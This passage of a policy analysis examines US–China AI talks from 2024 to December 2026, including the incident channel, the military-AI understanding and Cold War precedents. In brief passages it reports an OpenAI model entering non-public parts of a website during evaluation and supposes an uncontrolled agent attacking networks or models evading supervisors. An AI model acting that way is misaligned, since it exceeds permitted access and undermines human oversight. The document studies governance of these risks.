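This was a clear case of linkage, although Beijing may not have given up much that it wanted. American officials had already complained that China was not responding to their proposals from the first round. The two governments had not announced a second round when Biden left office in January 2025.

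### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The first government talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, came out of the same San Francisco summit. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

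China therefore raised the technology dispute at the first meeting of the AI talks. It did not publicly make a second meeting conditional on lifting the restrictions, but the two sides held no second round under Biden.

The two governments did reach one agreement on AI without a further round of talks. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, each government reported in its own written account, in closely matching words, that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and neither country was known to be planning to give AI control of that decision. Still, Beijing agreed to it four months after halting the arms control consultations, so the presidents could agree on a statement about nuclear weapons while their specialists were not meeting.

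Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Xi named AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

The White House's published results of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 do not mention AI, though the presidents may have discussed it. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, and announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. AI was already a source of tension between the two countries. Shortly before the visit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

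### The September 2026 agreement

The talks that produced the SI Dialogue began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for each country to alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

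Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that He and Bessent had led a "first dialogue" on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to CCTV News (2026). The ministry said follow-up would go through the same trade channel, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) also reported. Beijing had also called the Geneva meeting the "first", so the commerce ministry probably meant the first in the trade channel. Diplomats and security officials had led the AI talks in 2024, but by 2026 tariff negotiators were leading them.

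Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of results.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Bilateral communication channel | The same |
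| Global rules | No drift toward global governance | A central role for the United Nations |

The first four rows come from the written lists, as quoted in Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and set out in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The last row comes from remarks officials made within days of the lists.

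The two lists contain nearly the same commitments but differ in what they call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Asked about the agreement on 28 September, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). That was China's name for the Geneva talks. Either Xi agreed to a term that his officials then ignored, or the White House overstated what he had accepted. The difference could matter because "super intelligence" could suggest only the most advanced models while "AI" covers much more, so the two governments may not mean the same systems.

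The disagreement over global rules has more substance. Washington wanted the arrangement to stay bilateral, while Beijing hoped it would lead to something wider. In a post quoted by Stan, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo said that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of a fairer system. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Wang Yi, the foreign minister, said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

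Neither list is a treaty, and the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but it concerns the kind of contact that China cut in 2022.

It also remained unclear who would take part in the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. According to Beijing Daily (2026), the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department responsible but did not name it.

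### What the incident channel is meant to carry

Bessent described the channel on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. Either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also said the dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

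Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent, a model that can act on its own through a computer, and the agent began attacking networks in China. Chinese officials could easily mistake this for an American government operation. A quick message explaining what had happened might help them stop the attack. But the message would be useful only if they believed it, and a government that had launched such an attack would have good reason to send the same message.

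The public texts do not define an incident. The American proposal in New York covered events that count as national security threats, but in the first few hours a company and a government might disagree widely about whether an event qualifies. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Bessent was still describing the channel as something they were setting up.

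Some in Beijing want firmer terms. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, sets out three aims for the November talks. The first is to agree on how to classify and grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second is to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do when a government fails to report one. The third is to bring more countries into the discussion. The article says that time was short in September, so the two sides planned to discuss the specifics in November. It draws partly on unnamed people involved in the Chinese negotiations, so it is better evidence of what Beijing was considering than of an agreed agenda.

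A penalty for failing to report would make reporting over a telephone line mandatory, and no published American statement proposes one. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The dialogue may also take up dangers from outside both governments. Bessent has said only that future discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency. This is the part of the plan that most resembles the old nonproliferation agenda.

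*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency. Otherwise, an alert line could connect officials who have never dealt with each other and have no shared understanding of what an alert means.

### Comparing how to test models

In the same speech Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Developers run such tests to check, for example, whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected network, or whether the model itself would evade the people supervising it. They then decide whether the model needs more safeguards before release.

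Bessent did not say what an exchange of this kind would include. Officials could describe how they choose tests and what result would worry them without revealing much about any model. Sharing the tests themselves would be more useful but riskier, because a test of whether a model can attack a power grid has to contain a good deal of information about how to attack one. Sharing results would show each government how capable the other's best models were. The September lists mention only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", so testing was an American expectation and not yet a published commitment by both governments.

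ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026) reported the testing plan to Chinese readers without objection. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation and careful handling of differences. Writing in Caixin (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would go beyond comparing methods, since it would mean discussing rules for companies.

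### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The report presents this as Xi's own call, not as a joint agreement. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

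Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The same day, he said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if by guardrails he meant only arrangements with China.

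Bessent made the most specific claim, in a television interview after returning to Washington. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He immediately added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin unless a human is involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives all three versions.

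A promise about *any* military decision would cover a drone choosing its target or an air defence system firing at an incoming missile, while a promise about major operations might leave both to a machine. "Involved" is also vague, since it would include a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

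In Lima the two governments had made a narrower promise, about nuclear weapons alone, and both included it in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more, but the evidence for it is one American official's recollection and a general statement by Xi that is consistent with it.

It is unclear whether the November exchange of the SI Dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may have treated their discussions there as the exchange. A picture caption in Caixin five days later still listed the next session for November, though it may have repeated the governments' September announcement. As of 5 December, no participant list, agenda or result had been published for a separate session, and there was no public sign that the incident channel was in use. Trump and Xi were due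 to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The technology disputes

While these talks went on, both governments were tightening their control over the technology.

- **Chips and cloud access.** On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips further, including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule on data centres took effect on the day the presidents met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few. In early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval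 to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).
- **Distillation.** This means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, less than two weeks before Bessent met He in New York, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it to American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique when the two sides discussed it in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).
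- **Chinese export controls.** On 16 October China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public and leaves out access through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.
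- **Supply chains.** In mid-November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries.

Neither government has publicly made the AI talks depend on any of these disputes, and each passed up an opportunity to do so. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning whether the supply-chain agreement would affect the coming summit. She criticised "exclusive" groups in AI, but about the summit she said only that the two sides were in touch, according to China News Service (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military use. In the same interview he defended the new chip restrictions and called Chinese models "dangerous".

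The trade channel does bring the disputes close to the AI talks, because the same people handle both. On 6 November, Vice Premier He complained to Bessent and Greer about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The published summary does not mention AI or threaten to stop any talks. The vice premier may have said more in private, and he would not need to state a condition for Bessent to understand that the subjects were connected.

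Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and tariffs were still unresolved when the leaders left Shenzhen. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. But China suspended talks in 2022 and 2024 over Taiwan. It did not announce a comparable list of cancelled talks in response to the chip controls that Washington imposed between those suspensions, in October 2022 and October 2023. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States had to handle the Taiwan issue properly to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship.

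## Whether a US–China AI channel could be protected in the same way

Taiwan is the dispute most likely to interrupt the AI talks, and Xi raised it again in Shenzhen. The US–Soviet consultations survived comparable disputes because they took little effort and drew little attention, and because each government would have lost something by ending them. Several conditions helped make that possible, but only some hold for AI.

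### Keeping dangerous tools from others

Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The nearest equivalent for AI is keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals and terrorists, who might use a model to hack a bank or design a pathogen. ThinkTankWeekly's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026) reports that a May 2026 Brookings analysis found room for joint work against such groups even while the two countries compete. The analysis proposed non-binding safety guidelines, limited sharing of intelligence on threats, and an emergency hotline. Some Chinese experts share this worry. One scholar, whose views appear in aisafetychina, a newsletter from the Beijing research group Concordia AI, points to the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities beyond governments.

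A US–China AI channel would be easier to protect than the nuclear talks in one way, because neither government needs the goodwill of a terrorist group. In the nuclear case, Washington needed Pakistan and Moscow needed India. Hackers are a harder subject, because Washington has long accused Beijing of sponsoring some of them. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said after Shenzhen that attackers were already using Chinese models.

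Washington and Beijing have much less common ground on third states than Washington and Moscow did. Moscow sold few nuclear plants outside its own bloc, so it had little to lose from restraint, whereas American and Chinese AI companies want the same foreign customers. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa, an economist in Washington, said in October that Chinese developers could influence the world market without matching American companies at every point. An AI version of the trigger list would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can attach safeguards to a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

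### The contest over the technology itself

The most serious difference is that the US–Soviet consultations concerned other countries' weapons. American officials could discuss Libya's spent fuel without telling Moscow anything about American warheads, and nothing that happened in Libya would have changed the balance between the two arsenals. Talks on advanced AI concern the capability that the US and China are competing over, so an American official who explains which test results worry the government also reveals something about what the best American models can do.

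"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said of the competition on 8 September, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American and Chinese goals for the world order are "fundamentally at odds" and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape it. On that view, the two governments cannot set the technology race aside as a separate problem, because it follows from their political conflict.

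McDonnell found that nuclear cooperation lasted longer when neither side expected to gain on the other, when leaders took a long view, and when cheating was hard to hide. AI does badly on all three:

- Relative advantage matters more when the race is close. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year, as China Daily reported. A small leak of know-how could therefore matter a good deal.
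- Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a task for decades. A lead in AI can shrink within months, which makes it harder for leaders to give up a short-term gain.
- A reactor is difficult to conceal, but a government could easily leave out an AI incident or describe it misleadingly.

The Cold War comparison may not appeal to Beijing. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion columnist describes mentioning US–Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Nuclear talks did not bring down the Soviet Union, and one remark is poor evidence of Chinese policy. But when Americans offer the precedent as encouragement, some Chinese listeners are likely to remember that the Soviet Union lost the Cold War.

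Some US–Soviet channels, including the naval meetings and the commission on SALT compliance, survived even though they dealt directly with the two powers' own forces, so the difference between the cases does not settle whether an AI channel could be protected. But officials in those channels were applying rules that their governments had already accepted, and the United States and China have no agreed rules on AI.

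### What the AI talks lack

The IAEA gave American and Soviet officials regular meetings, inspectors to support and a reason to be in the same city. AI has no such agency, and the US and Chinese governments disagree about whether it should. Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

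This quarrel also has a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In the AI case, the leading country is the one that objects to an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, cites a study that contrasts the plan's failure with the relative success of the NPT.

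For now, the AI talks follow the schedule of the trade consultations. Bessent and He discussed tariffs and AI at the same meeting in September, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). This gives the two sides regular occasions to discuss AI, much as IAEA board meetings did for the US–Soviet consultations, but it also exposes the AI talks to every dispute over tariffs.

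**Long-serving staff.** Scott Singer writes in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. China's science and industry ministries took part only in support of the foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trade negotiators had taken over by 2026, so few of the people who met in Geneva can have built a working relationship.

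Researchers in the two countries have had more practice working together than their governments have. In the data that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that this kind of joint work grew while cooperation between the governments collapsed. These researchers could supply experts and a shared vocabulary, but they cannot speak for their own government to warn another about an attack.

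The US–Soviet consultations got so little publicity that cancelling them would not have worked as a public protest. The SI Dialogue, by contrast, began at a state visit, and the two governments publicly dispute its name. Berkowitz noted that some people have already compared the incident channel to a Cold War "red telephone". Cancelling a round would make headlines, which is what a government looking for a way to protest wants.

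Publicity may be unavoidable at the start, though. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that a "green light from the top in China" mattered because officials there could then begin to talk. If he is right, a channel as obscure as the US–Soviet consultations might never have got permission to meet.

The Soviet state ran its nuclear industry, and the American government licensed nuclear exports. But private companies build the most advanced American AI models, and they will usually learn of an accident before any official does. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that publishes Australian health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's records had been exposed, according to EconoTimes.

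If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, the incident channel would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed quickly and told Washington. American officials can promise to share what they know, but they may have nothing to share unless companies are required to report incidents. Beijing has more direct power over Chinese companies, though a local manager who fears punishment may also fail to report one.

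### A narrower agenda

The best reply to all this is that the two governments need not discuss who is ahead and could limit the talks to misuse by criminals and terrorists, theft of models, accidents and loss of control. This would bring the agenda closer to that of the US–Soviet consultations, which included protecting nuclear material from theft.

There is some evidence that the two countries see these dangers in similar ways. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies in their original languages, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy.

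The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and Trump has since rescinded one of the most important American ones, an executive order by Biden. The researchers also relied on discussion instead of a formal measure to check that they had coded the texts consistently. The overlap suggests that officials could probably understand each other, but it is not evidence that they would trust each other with anything sensitive.

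Chinese concern has since shifted from what an AI system might generate to what it might do, as AI agents have become common, according to Concordia AI findings cited in a Jewish World Review column. The number of Chinese papers produced each month on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

Research labelled "safety" can still affect the competition between the two countries. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of joint safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*: it might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage shared software. Their example of the first risk is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improves both safety and performance.

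They applied these dangers to four kinds of work. Shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems seemed less risky, while shared infrastructure and model testing seemed harder. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident counts as a protocol. Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for evaluating models before release could belong to either group, depending on how much detail officials share.

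| Subject | What officials could exchange | What would bring the competition back |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Warnings about groups and their methods | Details of what a particular model makes possible; accusations of state-backed hacking |
| Theft of models | Standards for protecting the files that contain a model | Details of a company's own defences; the dispute over distillation |
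| Accidents | A definition of an incident, and a list of facts to report | Technical evidence of how a system failed |
| Loss of control | Ways to contain an agent, or to test a model that knows it is under test | Results for particular models |

Theft is the weakest topic for the channel, because Washington would be discussing it with a government whose companies it suspects of copying American models. Accidents are the strongest topic, because both governments would lose if one of them mistook a malfunction for an attack, and a warning need not reveal how the system works. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, is a useful precedent. Its members used only cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution, so each country knew beforehand what the others could see. The United States and China could likewise agree in advance on which facts an alert should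 contain.

The Cold War also suggests that the more technical subjects may be harder to discuss. In the early 1960s the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher who worked with Siddiqui, compared cases of this kind and found that more complicated safety technology required closer cooperation and much more trust, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Most methods for controlling an AI agent are closer to that complicated technology than to the early locks.

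Experts in both countries favour starting small. The scholar in aisafetychina called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects where the risks are plainly shared, including exchanges on safety testing, agreement on terms, communication about incidents, and joint or parallel emergency exercises for officials. At the Brookings event in October, Chan suggested "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

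They disagree about how small to start. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects even this as too ambitious for the next phase and proposes only continuing ties between technical experts in government agencies.

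Supporters of a narrow agenda tend to overlook that comparing incident forms will not reduce the main danger if it comes from two countries rushing to build ever more capable systems. The Center for American Progress wants Washington to discuss the pace of development with Beijing, a subject central to their competition. The US–Soviet consultations had the same limitation, but they left the arms race to other negotiators, and there are none on AI.

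### Arguments over whether to talk at all

Some former American officials defend the talks as being in the United States' own interest. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She also asked how the United States could understand or exploit Chinese vulnerabilities if it shut itself out (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

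This argument is persuasive in Washington, but Chinese officials who read that the talks are a way to find their weaknesses have good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements. McDonnell similarly advised that inspections should be thorough enough to catch cheating but not so intrusive that they become a way to collect intelligence. The talks would probably give each side some insight into the other, but they will last longer if neither side advertises this as their purpose.

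The harshest critics think Beijing would cheat. NIPP (2026), a July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, claims that American companies would obey an agreement because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this to German behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour under arms control. It also claims that China wants limits because it is behind.

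The first charge is a serious objection to a treaty that restricts development, since nobody yet has a reliable way to check compliance. It is a much weaker objection to the SI Dialogue, which has so far produced no limits to break. China could still send false alerts or withhold real ones, but the United States would then be about as badly informed as it is without a channel. The second charge weakens as the gap between American and Chinese models narrows. If Chinese models caught up, China would lose that reason to seek limits, and some Americans might start to favor them.

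China might also use the talks to bargain over chips. In his Carnegie Endowment commentary, Singer says Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. He is mainly defending the controls, but rejecting such a deal would also help insulate the talks from the dispute over chips. If China had agreed to safety measures in exchange for looser controls, it could drop them the next time Washington tightened the rules.

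### A hypothetical arms sale to Taiwan

Suppose a round of AI talks is due in Beijing in October 2027, and a week beforehand Washington announces a large sale of missiles to Taiwan. Beijing will want to show its anger, and the AI talks are an obvious target, because in 2024 it responded to such sales by halting discussion of another round of arms control talks. A case like this is quite likely. In May 2026 the NCAFP (2026), a New York foreign-policy committee, predicted that tensions over Taiwan would rise before the 2028 elections.

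#### A dialogue led by the presidents' envoys

People close to the two presidents, as Bessent and He are now, could run the talks. The NCAFP recommends reviving something like the channel between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi. It thinks regular channels of this sort could help prevent unintended escalation.

The October round would probably not go ahead as planned, because a cabinet minister's visit is public and Beijing could hardly welcome one that week. The envoys might instead meet somewhere discreet to discuss the arms sale, since a channel of this kind exists partly to handle such crises. They might then discuss AI for only ten minutes at the end.

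Linkage would also be easy. The same two people would be responsible for tariffs, chips and AI, so either could offer or withhold something on one subject to get a result on another, without having to state a condition.

Envoys would be best at changing what governments do, because they can make promises on a president's behalf and make ministries keep them. The 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons came from that level. Envoys can also repair a broken channel, since it took a summit to restart the military talks that China had suspended in 2022. The tradeoff is that envoy talks would lack a dependable schedule and most of the technical detail.

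#### A standing technical group with fixed dates

The alternative is a group of specialists from named agencies who meet, say, every March and October, on dates fixed two years ahead, and issue no communiqué. In April 2024, CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* called for regular, structured talks, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped that the November 2026 exchange would lead to "a structured ongoing dialogue".

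If US–China meetings had fixed dates, they would go ahead unless one side cancelled. The US–Soviet consultations lapsed in 1981 because each round needed a new proposal and nobody in Washington got round to making one. Beijing would gain little attention by cancelling a meeting of engineers.

But Beijing made that decision in 2022, when it cancelled the military maritime safety meetings. The October round would be more likely to survive under this design than under the other, but it might well be cancelled too. It would be safer if Chinese agencies already relied on it for something, such as early warning of attacks on their own networks.

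Talks between engineers would be harder to link to other disputes, because engineers cannot bargain over tariffs or export licences. Their superiors could still cancel the meeting on political grounds or tell them to be unhelpful. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower turned to technical talks on verifying a nuclear test ban, expecting reasonable scientists to agree on the facts. McDonnell recounts that the Soviet scientists came under political pressure and used their expertise to discredit the American arguments.

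The group's influence on conduct would be modest and slow. It could agree on what counts as an incident and perhaps improve how each country tests its models. By design, it would have no authority to make OpenAI or DeepSeek delay a release or to commit either government to restraint, so it could not address the pace of development.

#### Combining the two

The US and Chinese presidents could publicly authorise the technical group once and then leave it alone. The US–Soviet consultations went on quietly for years before Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed them in 1985, but Beijing may require approval from the top before its specialists can do anything. The presidents could also suspend the group, so this arrangement would help only if both lost interest in using the group as a signal.

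If Washington delayed the arms sale until November to protect the round, it would save one meeting but show Beijing that it could influence arms sales to Taiwan by scheduling AI talks. American critics would soon say so. The delay would therefore link the talks to arms sales, although its purpose was to keep the two separate.

A more practical precaution would be to keep the incident channel separate from the meetings. Duty officers could staff it around the clock and exchange a test message every week, as operators do on other hotlines. Beijing could then cancel the October round in protest and still answer if an American company lost control of an agent that night. The officers would know each other less well than officials who met twice a year, and they might misread an unusual message. The separation would therefore work best if the two governments agreed on the wording of alerts before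 any dispute.
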